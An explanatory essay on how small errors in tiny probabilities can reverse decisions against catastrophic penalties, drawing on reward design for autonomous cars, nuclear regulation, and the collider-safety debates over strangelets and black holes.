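# How errors in tiny probabilities decide trade-offs against catastrophic penalties

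## Finding the probability at which the choice flips

Many choices offer a modest, nearly certain gain but carry a small chance of disaster. A plant manager might put off an inspection to keep the line running. A software agent might run a cleanup command that saves an hour of work but has a very small chance of destroying a database that nobody can restore. The standard method in decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, is to assign numbers to the gain and the disaster, multiply the disaster's number by its probability, and compare the result with the gain. Safety engineers use versions of this method, and designers of artificial agents build it into their systems' objectives.

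The arithmetic is simple, but it multiplies a very large penalty by a probability that is usually very small. An error of a thousandth of a percentage point in that probability can reverse the choice. One can work out in advance how large an error would change a given choice, starting from the probability at which acting and refraining have equal expected value.

### Expected penalty and break-even probability

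Suppose an action brings a benefit $B$ and has a probability $p$ of a harmful outcome, which costs a penalty $L$. The penalty is huge but finite. The *expected penalty* is $pL$, the probability of the harmful outcome multiplied by the penalty attached to it. It is what the harm would cost per act, on average, over a very long run of identical acts. Refraining is worth zero, and acting is worth

$$B - pL.$$

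The benefit $B$ equals the expected penalty $pL$ when $p = B/L$. This ratio is the *break-even probability*, and the action is worth taking only if $p$ is below it.

If an action has a benefit of 1 and a possible penalty of 1,000,000 in the same unit, the break-even probability of harm is 1 in a million. Suppose an agent estimates the probability of harm at 1 in 10 million when the true value is 1 in 100,000.

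| Probability of harm | Expected penalty | Value of acting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million (the agent's estimate) | 0.1 | +0.9 |
| 1 in a million (break-even) | 1 | 0 |
| 1 in 100,000 (the truth) | 10 | −9 |

The agent goes ahead, expecting to gain 0.9, and on average loses 9 each time.

(The formula credits the benefit even when the harm occurs. If a catastrophe also wipes out the benefit, the break-even probability becomes $B/(B+L)$, which here is 1 in 1,000,001. The correction only matters when the penalty is a few times the benefit.)

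People who set penalties often skip this division. A reinforcement learning system learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. For self-driving cars, according to *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the simplest way to put safety into the reward is a negative number for a collision and zero otherwise. Together with the reward for arriving, that number implies a break-even crash probability, whether or not anyone has calculated it. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, calculated it for nine published reward functions. They compared a drive that reaches its destination, a drive that crashes halfway, and a car that never leaves its parking space, and looked for the success probability $p$ at which setting off scores the same as staying parked:

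$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{arrive}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}.$$

Their $1-p$ is the break-even crash probability. They then converted it into kilometres per collision, which is easier to judge, by multiplying the length of a trip by $p/(1-p) + 0.5$. The 0.5 accounts for the distance covered on the trip that ends in a crash. If arriving scores +1, crashing −10 and staying parked 0, the car should set off if it averages more than 10.5 trip lengths per crash. For a 10 km commute, the threshold is one crash every 105 km.

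Seven of the nine published reward functions scored the crash above staying parked, so no crash probability, however high, would make staying parked the better choice. Even the strictest function would have scored driving above staying parked for a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk American 16- or 17-year-old is roughly estimated to. One of the nine came from a racing game, and Knox and colleagues exempt it from real-world standards. All eight teams that described their design process had tuned the reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably.

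One argument for low penalties is that a learner that still drives badly and is penalized heavily for crashes may learn, correctly, that it should never move, and then it stops improving. Knox and colleagues answer that a designer can start with a small collision weight and raise it to its true value as the driving gets better. The small weight is then only a training aid, and the final weight still reflects how bad a crash is.

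The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) states its thresholds for reactors outright and leaves the ratio of benefit to penalty implicit. Under *RG 1.174*, its guide for operators who want to change a plant's licensing terms, the staff will consider a change that raises the frequency of core damage by less than 1 in a million per reactor-year, whether or not the operator has calculated the plant's total. Between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000, the operator has to show that the total stays under 1 in 10,000. Above 1 in 100,000, the staff would not normally consider the change. On this scale, the running example's agent would class its action as very small when the true figure was at the edge of what the staff would normally consider. The NRC also asks for more detailed analysis the closer a result comes to a threshold, which seems right, because an estimate a thousand times below break-even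 can be wrong by a much larger factor than one ten times below it before the choice flips.

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, discusses a much higher threshold, computer scientist Scott Aaronson's "Faust parameter", which is the highest probability of human extinction that a person would accept in exchange for continued AI development. Aaronson puts his own at 2%. If 2% is his break-even probability, he values the gain from continued development at a fiftieth of the loss from extinction.

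### Absolute error and relative error

The *absolute error* of an estimate is the difference between the estimate and the truth, and the *relative error* is the factor by which the estimate is off. In the running example, the absolute error is 0.0000099, just under a thousandth of a percentage point, which sounds excellent, but the relative error is a factor of 100, which sounds dreadful.

The absolute error multiplied by the penalty is 9.9, the whole distance from +0.9 to −9. With this penalty, the same error shifts the expected penalty by 9.9 at any probability. If the probability of harm were 30%, though, the expected penalty would be 300,000, and raising it to 300,009.9 wouldn't matter because the action would be ruled out either way. If the penalty were only 2, break-even would be at 50%, and the error would change the value of acting by about 0.00002. An error of a thousandth of a percentage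 point is therefore harmless when the penalty is mild or the estimate is far from break-even. But with a catastrophic penalty, break-even is only a ten-thousandth of a percentage point above zero, so any estimate that favours acting is close enough to it for this error to reverse the choice.

Relative error is the better measure for tiny probabilities. The agent's estimate is one-tenth of the break-even probability, so acting is the right choice unless the true probability is more than ten times the estimate.

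*Probabilities might be off by one percentage point*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses a survey question that asked respondents to choose between averting 1,000 DALYs (disability-adjusted life years, a unit of lost health) for certain and averting 100,000 with a probability of 1.5%. The gamble averts 1,500 DALYs in expectation, more than the certain option. But the poster suggests, without much justification, that most real-world probabilities could be off by a whole percentage point. Lowering both probabilities by one point reduces the certain option to 990 DALYs in expectation and the gamble to 500. Raising the gamble's probability by one point increases its expected value to 2,500.

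This rule cannot hold universally. A commenter objected to it with some tiny probabilities that people use with confidence, including a chance of about 0.001% of being struck by lightning today. The poster replied that the true figure for their own location and weather could be a few orders of magnitude lower, and that someone who accepted 0.001% and would pay $25 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of death ought to spend $250 on lightning protection that day. So an example meant to show that small probabilities can be reliable may itself have been off by a factor of 100 or more. The poster did concede the cases in which someone can measure a rate. That distinction seems sound to me, because a lottery's odds can support a probability of one in a billion, while the output of an imperfect model with imprecise inputs cannot do so on its own.

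People are also poor at noticing relative errors of this size. Perfors and Van Dam (2018), in *Human decision making in black swan situations*, gave 519 online participants between 3,000 and 7,000 points, which they could exchange for money, and asked them to choose between two gambles. In one condition, the safer gamble had a 1 in 10,000 chance of wiping out all of a participant's points, and the better-paying gamble had a chance fifteen times as high. Most participants took the riskier gamble. It had the higher expected value only for people with fewer than 5,000 points, yet choices hardly varied with the number of points. When the safer gamble carried no risk of ruin, a bare majority preferred it, so participants were probably not treating the small probabilities as zero. They seem to have noticed that both gambles carried a risk and then compared the winnings.

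*Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* describes something similar for frightening risks, where people may value removing two dangers almost equally even though one is 20 times as likely as the other. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) asked laypeople to judge the accident risk of chemical plants and concluded that people need fairly rich context to tell low probabilities apart. A reviewer will probably react to "1 in 10 million" in an agent's reasoning much as they would to "1 in 100,000". Writing the break-even probability beside the estimate is an easy way to supply some context.

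### What each mistake costs

Regret here means the expected value an agent loses by making the wrong choice, calculated with the true probability $p$. An agent that wrongly refrains loses $B - pL$, which can never exceed the benefit. An agent that wrongly acts loses $pL - B$, which grows with $p$ up to nearly the whole penalty. In the running example, the maximum losses are 1 and 999,999, respectively.

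The larger maximum loss occurs only when the harm was certain to happen, and few agents would overlook a certain harm. But even errors of the same factor lead to different losses. An agent that mistakes a probability of 1 in 100,000 for 1 in 10 million loses 9 on average each time it acts, while one that makes the opposite mistake loses 0.9 on average each time it declines to act.

Häggström illustrates the trade-off with a taxi approaching a bridge that has begun to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but has a 1% probability of killing everyone in the car. A passenger who refuses a jump that would have gone well loses five minutes.

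The expected value already accounts for the asymmetry between penalty and benefit. Because the penalty is a million times the benefit, the break-even probability is 1 in a million rather than one half. An extra safety margin needs a separate reason, such as distrust of the argument that produced the estimate. Refusing also loses value, since a system that turns down 100,000 opportunities worth 0.9 each forgoes 90,000 in total.

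### The same act 100,000 times

A single act at 1 in 100,000 will almost certainly end well, and so will the next hundred. If the acts are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 100,000 of them is

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{100{,}000} \approx 1 - e^{-1} \approx 63\%.$$

At the agent's estimate of 1 in 10 million, the same run would have about a 1% chance of a catastrophe, so the agent expects a net gain of 90,000. At the true probability, the run causes one catastrophe on average, which outweighs the 100,000 in benefits and leaves an expected loss of 900,000.

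The agent is slow to discover the mistake from experience. After 10,000 acts there is still a 90% chance that nothing has gone wrong, in which case the agent has seen 10,000 units of benefit and no harm.

Whether repeating a risky act changes the break-even probability depends on what happens after a catastrophe. If life goes on with the same stakes, benefits and expected penalties grow in proportion, and the break-even probability per act stays the same. If the first catastrophe ends everything, the penalty has to include all the later benefits lost, and anyone who wants to survive the series needs to limit its total risk. Häggström warns against careless use of the Faust parameter for this reason. If a 2% risk is acceptable for one AI model, it is presumably acceptable for the next one and for every competitor's, and after a few dozen releases extinction is more likely than survival (from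 the 35th release, if each carries an independent 2% risk). Limiting the total risk to 2% over a hundred releases would allow about 0.02% for each.

Repetition does not improve people's intuitions much, either. Perfors and Van Dam also asked participants to set a policy for 2,000 plays of the same gambles. They chose somewhat more cautiously than for a single play, but the pattern of choices stayed the same.

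### Whether the probability dominates

Relative errors in the probability and the penalty affect the value $B - pL$ equally, because doubling either one doubles the expected penalty $pL$. The value changes by 1,000,000 per unit of probability and, at the agent's estimate, by 0.0000001 per unit of penalty, but this ratio of ten trillion comes from the units and doesn't make the probability the dominant source of error. A unit of probability is the entire range from impossible to certain, while a unit of penalty is a millionth of the penalty in question.

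What can differ is how well anyone knows them. Powers of ten are convenient here, because logarithms turn the product into a sum:

$$\log_{10}\frac{pL}{B} = \log_{10} p + \log_{10} L - \log_{10} B.$$

The choice flips where this expression passes zero. If the errors in the three terms are independent, their variances add. Let the spread (the standard deviation, in powers of ten) be 1 for the probability, 0.3 for the penalty and 0.1 for the benefit, which means typical errors of a factor of 10, 2 and 1.26. The total variance is

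$$1^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.1^2 = 1.10,$$

and the probability accounts for 1/1.10 of it, or about 91%. Give the penalty a spread of 1 as well and the total becomes 2.01, of which the probability's share is just under half.

The chance of choosing wrongly is a more practical measure than a share of variance. The agent's estimate is a factor of ten below break-even. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the agent has a 17% chance of choosing wrongly when the penalty is well known, and learning the exact probability would cut that to less than 0.1%. When the penalty is poorly known, the chance is 24%, and learning the exact probability would only cut it to 16%. A research budget should therefore be spent differently in the two cases.

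So the probability dominates only if the designer has fixed the penalty or someone knows it much better than the probability. A constant collision penalty meets this condition because it has no error for the agent that optimises it. If the designer instead scales the penalty with the car's speed at impact, an option that *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* also describes, the agent has to predict the penalty as well as the probability. And a penalty that is exact for the agent can still be a terrible measure of the harm a crash does, as the comparison with drunk teenagers suggests.

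When the penalty isn't set by a reward designer, it may well be known less precisely than the probability. Häggström calculates that a 1 in a million chance of killing all 8 billion people alive amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Counting instead the 10<sup>16</sup> future people in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate makes the penalty about a million times larger, so the same probability amounts to 10 billion expected deaths.

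The errors may also be correlated. An analyst who overlooks one way for a harm to spread can understate both its likelihood and its size, and then the variances of the two errors can't simply be added.

### Why the mean counts and the median does not

So far the agent's estimate has been a single number. Often, though, an agent has a range in mind and must decide which number from it to multiply by the penalty. Howard (1988) examined this question in *Uncertainty about Probability*, using nuclear plant failures as the example. For a single event, and without further information, logical consistency requires using the mean of the agent's distribution over the possible probabilities, not the median.

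If $p$ is uncertain, the expected penalty is the average of $pL$ over the values of $p$ the agent considers possible. When $L$ is constant, that equals $L$ times the average $p$. Suppose the agent gives equal credence to probabilities of 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100,000. The expected penalty is 0.1 in the first case and 10 in the second, which averages to 5.05, about five times the benefit. If the agent instead used the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, 1 in a million, it would be indifferent.

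A smoother belief has the same effect. Let it be lognormal, a bell curve on the scale of powers of ten, with a median of 1 in 10 million and a spread of one power of ten. About two-thirds of the belief then lies between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a million. The mean of a lognormal distribution is

$$\text{median} \times e^{s^2/2},$$

where $s$ is the spread in natural logarithms, here $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$. The multiplier is about 14, the mean is about 1.4 in a million, and acting is worth about −0.4. The agent's middle guess has not moved, and the decision has reversed. In fact this agent is 84% confident that the true probability lies below break-even, and it should still refrain. The remaining 16% of its belief supplies about 90% of the mean.

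*Probabilities might be off by one percentage point* observes in a footnote that symmetric errors leave the expected value unchanged. Near zero, however, asymmetry is hard to avoid. An estimate of 1.5% has room for an error of one percentage point in either direction, but an estimate of 1 in 10 million can be too high by at most 1 in 10 million and too low by a hundred or a thousand times that amount.

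Nuclear regulation follows the same practice. Operators compare mean values with the NRC thresholds, and they calculate those means by carrying the uncertainty about the inputs through the model. According to the guide, uncertainty about the model itself can't be treated as formally.

*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay for a contest on forecasts of AI risk, argues that "means are misleading" when uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. It treats an AI catastrophe as a chain of steps that all have to happen. Multiplying the average probabilities that 42 survey respondents gave for each step yields 18.7%. But a single unlikely step makes the whole chain unlikely, so low-risk worlds turn out to be common once the essay models the uncertainty about each step. Its best estimate is 1.6%, and it concludes that the real risk is more likely than not below 3%. On this view, the mean mostly reflects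 a minority of dangerous worlds and matches the risk in hardly any world we might live in.

A comment on the forum version, *Dissolving AI Risk*, argues against using the geometric mean with an example of two coin flips. The first coin is fair. If it lands heads, the second coin has a 99% chance of landing heads; if it lands tails, the second coin has a 1% chance. The ordinary average of the two cases gives a 50% chance of heads on the second flip. The geometric mean gives 9.9% for heads and 9.9% for tails, so the probabilities of the only two outcomes don't add up to 1. An agent that weighs a benefit against a penalty is placing a bet, so it should not use the geometric mean.

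Still, the essay's advice that funders spend more on finding out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world is reasonable for decisions that can wait. Howard's rule covers only decisions that an agent must make without further information. An agent with the lognormal belief above gets 0 by refraining. If it could learn the true probability first, it would go ahead 84% of the time and gain about 0.7 per decision on average. Finding out is therefore worth at most about 0.7 to the agent, which is a large part of the benefit of 1.

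A real weakness of the mean is that it depends on the spread of the belief, which is the part the agent knows least about. If the median stays at 1 in 10 million but the spread narrows to half a power of ten, the mean falls to 1.9 in 10 million and acting is worth +0.8. The choice flips at a spread of about 0.93 powers of ten, and hardly anyone knows their own uncertainty that precisely. If the spread widens to two powers of ten, the formula gives a mean of 0.4%, most of which comes from "probabilities" greater than 1, so the lognormal shape no longer makes sense. Using the median does not fix this weakness, because an agent that uses it acts as if the spread were zero.

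Using a pessimistic percentile does not help either. According to a National Academies appendix, decisions based on the tail of a distribution (its rare, extreme values) will typically misallocate scarce resources compared with decisions based on the mean. Häggström's reservation is more fundamental. He gives the 8,000 expected deaths very serious weight, but decision theorists still disagree about products of tiny probabilities and vast consequences, and he will not let such a product settle the question alone.

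Howard shows that the probability of a given number of failures in repeated trials depends on more of the distribution than its mean, so even the right mean does not fully describe the risk of a series of acts. If the agent with equal credence in 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100,000 treated its mean of about 5 in a million as the known probability, it would put the chance of at least one catastrophe in 100,000 acts at 40%. The correct figure is 32%, the average of 1% under the lower probability and 63% under the higher. The expected number of catastrophes is about 0.5 on either calculation, so the expected penalty is the same as long as each catastrophe carries the same penalty. A failure on the first act would not change the agent's estimate if the probability were known, but here it should make the agent almost certain that the higher probability is the true one and nearly double its estimate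 for the next act, to 9.9 in a million.

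## Allowing for a mistake in the reasoning behind an estimate

The agent's estimate of 1 in 10 million in the running example comes from a calculation. Even if the agent attaches a range to every input, carries the ranges through and takes the mean, the result still depends on this being the right calculation. Someone may have left out a way for the harm to happen, used a formula that doesn't fit the case or dropped a factor of a thousand. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) shows how to allow for such mistakes. When the reported probability is close to zero, the allowance is often much larger than that probability.

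### The part of the risk that a calculation leaves out

An analyst who calculates the probability of a catastrophe $X$ assumes that the argument $A$ behind the calculation is sound. The result is therefore $P(X \mid A)$, the probability of $X$ given $A$. The person who has to decide needs $P(X)$, and probability theory relates the two:

$$P(X) = P(A)\,P(X \mid A) + P(\neg A)\,P(X \mid \neg A).$$

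Here $\neg A$ is *argument failure*, the case in which the reasoning is unsound. The first term is the analyst's figure, reduced very slightly. The second is the chance that the argument has failed, multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it has. An analyst can allow for errors in parts of an argument, for instance by proving the same point in two ways, but cannot fully allow for the failure of the whole argument, because that allowance would need a further argument to support it.

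Ord and colleagues illustrate the formula with a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion. The table shows their numbers beside those for the running example.

| | Ord and colleagues | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Reported probability | 1 in a billion | 1 in 10 million |
| Chance of a flaw in the argument | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance of catastrophe given a flaw | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
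| Corrected probability | 1.001 in a million | 1.01 in 100,000 |

In the running example, the correction brings the estimate almost exactly to the true value, so acting is worth −9.1, not the +0.9 the agent expects. The possible flaw accounts for 99% of the corrected estimate. If the catastrophe did happen, a mistake in the reasoning would be a much more likely explanation than a 1 in 10 million accident.

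Refining the original calculation therefore barely helps. If the agent reworked it and got 1 in 10 billion, the corrected figure would still be about 1 in 100,000. Even an argument that the harm is impossible only sets $P(X \mid A)$ to zero and does not change the second term. Acting is worthwhile only if that term is below about 9 in 10 million. If the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw would have to be below about 1 in 1,100. If that second chance were 1 in 100, no more than about 1 in 11,000 such arguments could be flawed.

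Ord and colleagues recommend the extra work of making this correction only when the reported probability is tiny and the stakes are very high, because an addition of this size rarely changes the choice in other cases.

### Theory, model and calculation

Risk analysts usually distinguish uncertainty about the model from uncertainty about its parameters, the numbers that go into it. Ord and colleagues find this too coarse, because it has no place for an arithmetical slip or for a mistake in the science from which the model came. They split the soundness of an argument into three parts:

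$$P(A) = P(T)\,P(M \mid T)\,P(C).$$

$T$ means that the underlying theory is adequate, $M$ that the model is adequate, and $C$ that the calculations are correct. A theory can be adequate without being true. Newton's mechanics, for example, is accurate enough to predict an asteroid's path but not to describe an electron's orbitals. In the asteroid case, Newton's laws are the theory, the choice of which planets to include is part of the model, and the calculation derives a probability of impact from the model.

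Ord and colleagues give Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test on 1 March 1954, as an example of a model failure. The designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, and the actual yield was 15. They understood the relevant physics, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one fisherman died. The designers were experts in a hard science and knew the stakes were high.

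Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth was wrong because of an error in the theory behind it. Kelvin used the Earth's temperature and the way heat flows through rock to calculate an age of 20 to 40 million years, which was too low by a factor of more than 100. Nobody knew at the time that radioactive decay also heats the Earth, so Kelvin could not have found the missing heat by checking the model more carefully. A geologist who forgot radioactivity today would be making a modelling mistake, so whether an error is one of theory or of modelling depends on what people know.

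Calculation errors can be mundane. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. A bug in a widely used search routine in the Java libraries went unnoticed for nine years because it appeared only with very large lists. Bugs like this are a particular problem when estimating tail probabilities, since tests on ordinary inputs will not reveal them.

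A software agent about to run a cleanup command can check its own estimate in the same way. Its theory might be that the command deletes only what the manual describes. Its model would include the assumption that no folder on this machine links to the live database, and its calculation is the script that produced the figure of 1 in 10 million. Rerunning the script tests only the calculation.

### How often arguments fail

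Ord and colleagues looked for $P(\neg A)$ in published error rates. About 6 in 100,000 papers in MEDLINE, a large database of biomedical articles, had been retracted. A statistical model implies that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal's papers received as much scrutiny as those in the leading ones. For calculation errors, they used hospital studies, the median of which found mistakes in about 5% of drug administrations. Between 15% and 40% of those mistakes concerned the dose, which gives an error rate of 1–2% for sums that people do with a patient's life at stake. Risk analysts have more time and are probably better at arithmetic, but Ord and colleagues doubt that the analysts' error rate is many orders of magnitude lower, and suggest 1 in 1,000 per simple calculation.

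Neither rate applies exactly. Ord and colleagues concede that physics may be less prone to error than biomedicine. But journals retract a paper only after someone notices a serious flaw, so serious flaws should be more common than retractions.

A bigger problem is that most mistakes are small. Ord and colleagues also cite a finding that about 11% of statistical results sampled from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* were wrong, but largely because of rounding and transcription. The agent's estimate is ten times below break-even, so an error that doubled the probability of harm would not change its choice. Even the Castle Bravo mistake was only a factor of two to four. A 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe after a flaw is justified only if the flaw makes the estimate worthless, and neither the retraction rate nor the rate of dosing errors measures how often that happens. *Judicial Review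 of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) uses the figures to suggest a 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 chance of error in the safety case for a particle collider. The higher figure seems too pessimistic because most errors would not make the safety case worthless.

A commenter on *Evaluating Risks of Low-Probability High-Cost Events* (2009), a post on Bruce Schneier's security blog about the paper, objected that collider safety papers receive far more scrutiny than an average article. That is fair, but scrutiny can fail repeatedly on the same point. Johnson recounts how a magnet built for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), near Geneva, exploded during a test in 2007. The designers had overlooked a simple balance of forces, and reviewers missed the error in four engineering reviews between 1998 and 2002. A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 is best treated as a round number for trying out a decision.

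### Strangelets and the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider

Particle colliders are a rare case in which experts have had to defend a tiny probability estimate for an enormous loss. In 1999, shortly before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven in the United States was due to start, people worried that it might make a strangelet, a hypothetical particle of "strange matter", which contains a type of quark absent from ordinary matter. A long-lived, negatively charged strangelet might absorb one atomic nucleus after another until it had consumed the Earth.

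Brookhaven's *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* gives theoretical reasons for doubting every step. For example, strangelets small enough to come out of a collision would probably be too unstable to be dangerous, and heavy-ion collisions are a poor way to make them. The physicists also looked for evidence that depended less on theory in cosmic rays, the fast particles that have been striking the Moon for billions of years without destroying it.

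Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, found a loophole in the argument from the Moon. A strangelet that formed when a cosmic ray hit a stationary nucleus would move at nearly the speed of light and probably break up in its next collision. RHIC's beams meet head-on, so its strangelets might be almost at rest and survive. Dar and colleagues therefore used the rare head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space. Slow strangelets from these collisions would end up in newly forming stars and make them explode. Astronomers see only about five supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy, which limits the chance of a dangerous strangelet to 1 in 10<sup>19</sup> per collision. At 20 billion collisions a year, the risk from RHIC is less than 2 in a billion per year.

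Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in this argument. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, independently of the others, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-4})^{30} \approx 0.3\%.$$

They say that this would easily overshadow the estimate. But the 0.3% has to be multiplied by the chance of catastrophe given a mistake before it is compared with 2 in a billion. The product is larger than 2 in a billion only if the chance of catastrophe given a mistake exceeds about 1 in 1.5 million. Someone who finds the theoretical case against strangelets convincing might well put that chance lower.

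*Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (Kent, 2000) had made much the same point eight years earlier. To claim that a risk is below some tiny number, one needs at least that much confidence in every hypothesis behind the claim. Kent then looked for hypotheses that could fail. If strangelets lasted longer than a millionth of a second but less than about a million years, those made at RHIC could still destroy the Earth, while almost none of those made in space would survive long enough to reach a star.

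Physicists also misread their own figures. Dar and colleagues called it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Kent (2003) pointed out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that a yearly risk at their limit would make the Earth's destruction quite likely over that period. The first version of Brookhaven's review described a limit of 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". The reviewers dropped the phrase after Kent's criticism, and a refined calculation tightened the limit to 1 in 100,000. Kent's critique needed a correction too. Its 2004 journal version gave the limit as "one in 5,000", according to the citation in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), and the corrected 2015 text gives 1 in 10,000.

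All these figures are upper limits. The true risk could be zero, and Kent thinks it is, based on current theory. Kent still recommends treating each limit as if it were the actual risk, because a limit alone gives no reassurance if a risk that high would be unacceptable.

RHIC had been running for about five years when Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, identified a flaw in arguments that infer safety from the Earth's survival. Observers will always find that their own planet has survived, even if such catastrophes are common. Astronomers can also see other planets and very old stars that nothing has destroyed, which makes the flaw less serious. It matters most for vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state. The collapse would spread at the speed of light, so it would destroy any observer at the moment it became visible.

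Tegmark and Bostrom offered a replacement based on when the Earth formed. If catastrophes were frequent, most civilisations would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed about 9 billion years after the Big Bang. They inferred that natural catastrophes destroy a habitable planet at most about once in a billion years. Brookhaven's review suggested that colliders would trigger such disasters at least a thousand times less often than nature does, which put the risk from colliders at no more than about 1 in a trillion per year.

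Kent replied in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that the replacement also contained an error. An asteroid cannot destroy a planet that does not yet exist. If planets face a constant risk from the time they form, early and late ones are equally likely to survive their next few billion years, so the Earth's late formation is no evidence of how large that risk is. Kent added that the factor of a thousand would be only ten under the review's most cautious assumptions, which by itself would weaken the limit a hundredfold. In an extended version, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent and others for spotting loopholes. They now use the formation date only for vacuum decay, which could destroy a region before any planet forms in it, and they keep the factor of a thousand as an explicit assumption.

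Within about six years, physicists and philosophers had found flaws in the argument from the Moon, in its replacement, in the argument from the Earth's survival and in the first attempt to repair that argument. None of these flaws was evidence that RHIC was dangerous. For arguments of this kind, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw looks far too low, but the chance of catastrophe given a flaw may also be very low.

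### Black holes and the limit for the Large Hadron Collider

The main worry about the LHC was that it might create a black hole. Johnson describes how the case for its safety changed. In 1999, physicists assured people that no collider in the foreseeable future could make one. In 2001, two teams showed that the LHC might, under certain assumptions. A 2003 report for CERN, which runs the LHC, argued that any such black hole would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, an effect nobody has observed. After a pioneer of the theory questioned it in 2004, CERN commissioned new work, and the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano completed a more elaborate argument in 2008.

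Ord and colleagues did not try to estimate the remaining risk. They asked what someone would have to believe in order to accept it. Destroying the Earth would kill at least the 6.5 billion people then alive. If 1,000 expected deaths is the most that anyone should accept,

$$P(X \mid \neg A)\,P(\neg A) \le \frac{1{,}000}{6.5 \times 10^9} \approx 1.5 \times 10^{-7}.$$

If only 1 in 10,000 arguments of this quality has a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues thought it too bold to assume this without a substantive argument, and they concluded that the safety report should not be the final assessment of the LHC's risk.

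The limit of 1,000 expected deaths is an illustration, and a generous one. Kent notes that Dar and colleagues' upper bound on the chance of disaster at RHIC, 2 in 100 million over ten years, allows up to 120 expected deaths. He doubts that any government would have approved an experiment certain to kill 120 people. With a limit of 10 expected deaths, the highest acceptable chance of disaster given a flaw falls to 0.0015%.

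The leader of the panel that assessed the risk for CERN called it "absurd" to multiply such a limit by the world's population. Johnson describes physicists who avoided the question by not giving probabilities, and CERN's chief science officer told a reporter that staff had instructions to say the probability was zero. Answering zero only removes the first term of the formula, which was already negligible.

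### What remains when the argument fails

The estimate now depends on $P(X \mid \neg A)$, which Ord and colleagues admit is the hardest number to estimate. Commenters on Schneier's blog thought this made the method useless. One complained that the paper combines unknowable probabilities and produces "illustrative, but utterly uninformative answers". The same commenter wanted to treat asteroids, which have a track record, separately from disasters that exist only in speculative theories.

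In *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2010) offers a way to quantify the allowance for faulty reasoning. Suppose an election model gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning, and nothing else is known about the race. Disastrous programming bugs and website staff swapping two candidates' numbers both happen more often than one time in a billion. The confidence inside the argument is 999,999,999 in a billion, but the confidence outside it, which allows for such errors, should be much lower. If the model is broken, the incumbent's chance of winning goes back to roughly 50%.

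On this view, $P(X \mid \neg A)$ is the probability one would have given without the argument. As Alexander observes, an argument with a 99% chance of being sound can therefore lower a probability by at most a factor of 100, whatever number it produces. In the running example, a 99.9% reliable argument can lower the probability by at most a factor of 1,000, so the agent who starts from 1 in 100 can't get below 1 in 100,000.

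The agent can now look for evidence, such as how often commands of this type have destroyed something irreplaceable on similar machines. If the starting figure is 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100, the corrected probability is 2 in 10 million, and acting is worth +0.8. Reasonable people could disagree about which machines are similar enough to count, and that alone might determine whether the agent should act. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends using rough expert judgements because a choice can be unavoidable, and doing nothing is one of the options. That seems a good reason to use such judgements, even though they remain rough.

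We may also still know something about a risk after an argument about it fails. A commenter on Alexander's post noted that the same theory predicts both that the LHC might produce black holes and that they would evaporate. If the theory is nonsense, we also lose the reason to expect black holes. The danger lies in the narrower case where black holes form but don't evaporate. It helps to ask separately what happens if the theory, the model or the calculation fails, because an arithmetic error leaves the physical reasons for safety intact, while a false theory may not.

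Shortly before the 2016 US presidential election, the Princeton Election Consortium's *All estimates point toward HRC>50% probability. What determines the exact number?* put Hillary Clinton's chance of losing at 1–2%. Making one assumption more conservative raised it to about 5%. FiveThirtyEight put it at 30–40%, and she lost. One election cannot show which forecast was best, but the disagreement between the models was much larger than the 1–2% chance of error in the first forecast.

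### Whether doubt could lower the estimate

A flaw in the reasoning might also mean that the harm is less likely than estimated, but allowing for this can barely lower an estimate that is already close to zero. If an agent estimates the chance of harm at 1 in 10 million, it might then allow for a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed. This would lower the estimate by a tenth of a percent if the flaw meant that the harm was impossible, but multiply it by about 10,000 if the flaw meant that the harm was certain. When an estimate is close to 100%, allowing for a flaw lowers it instead.

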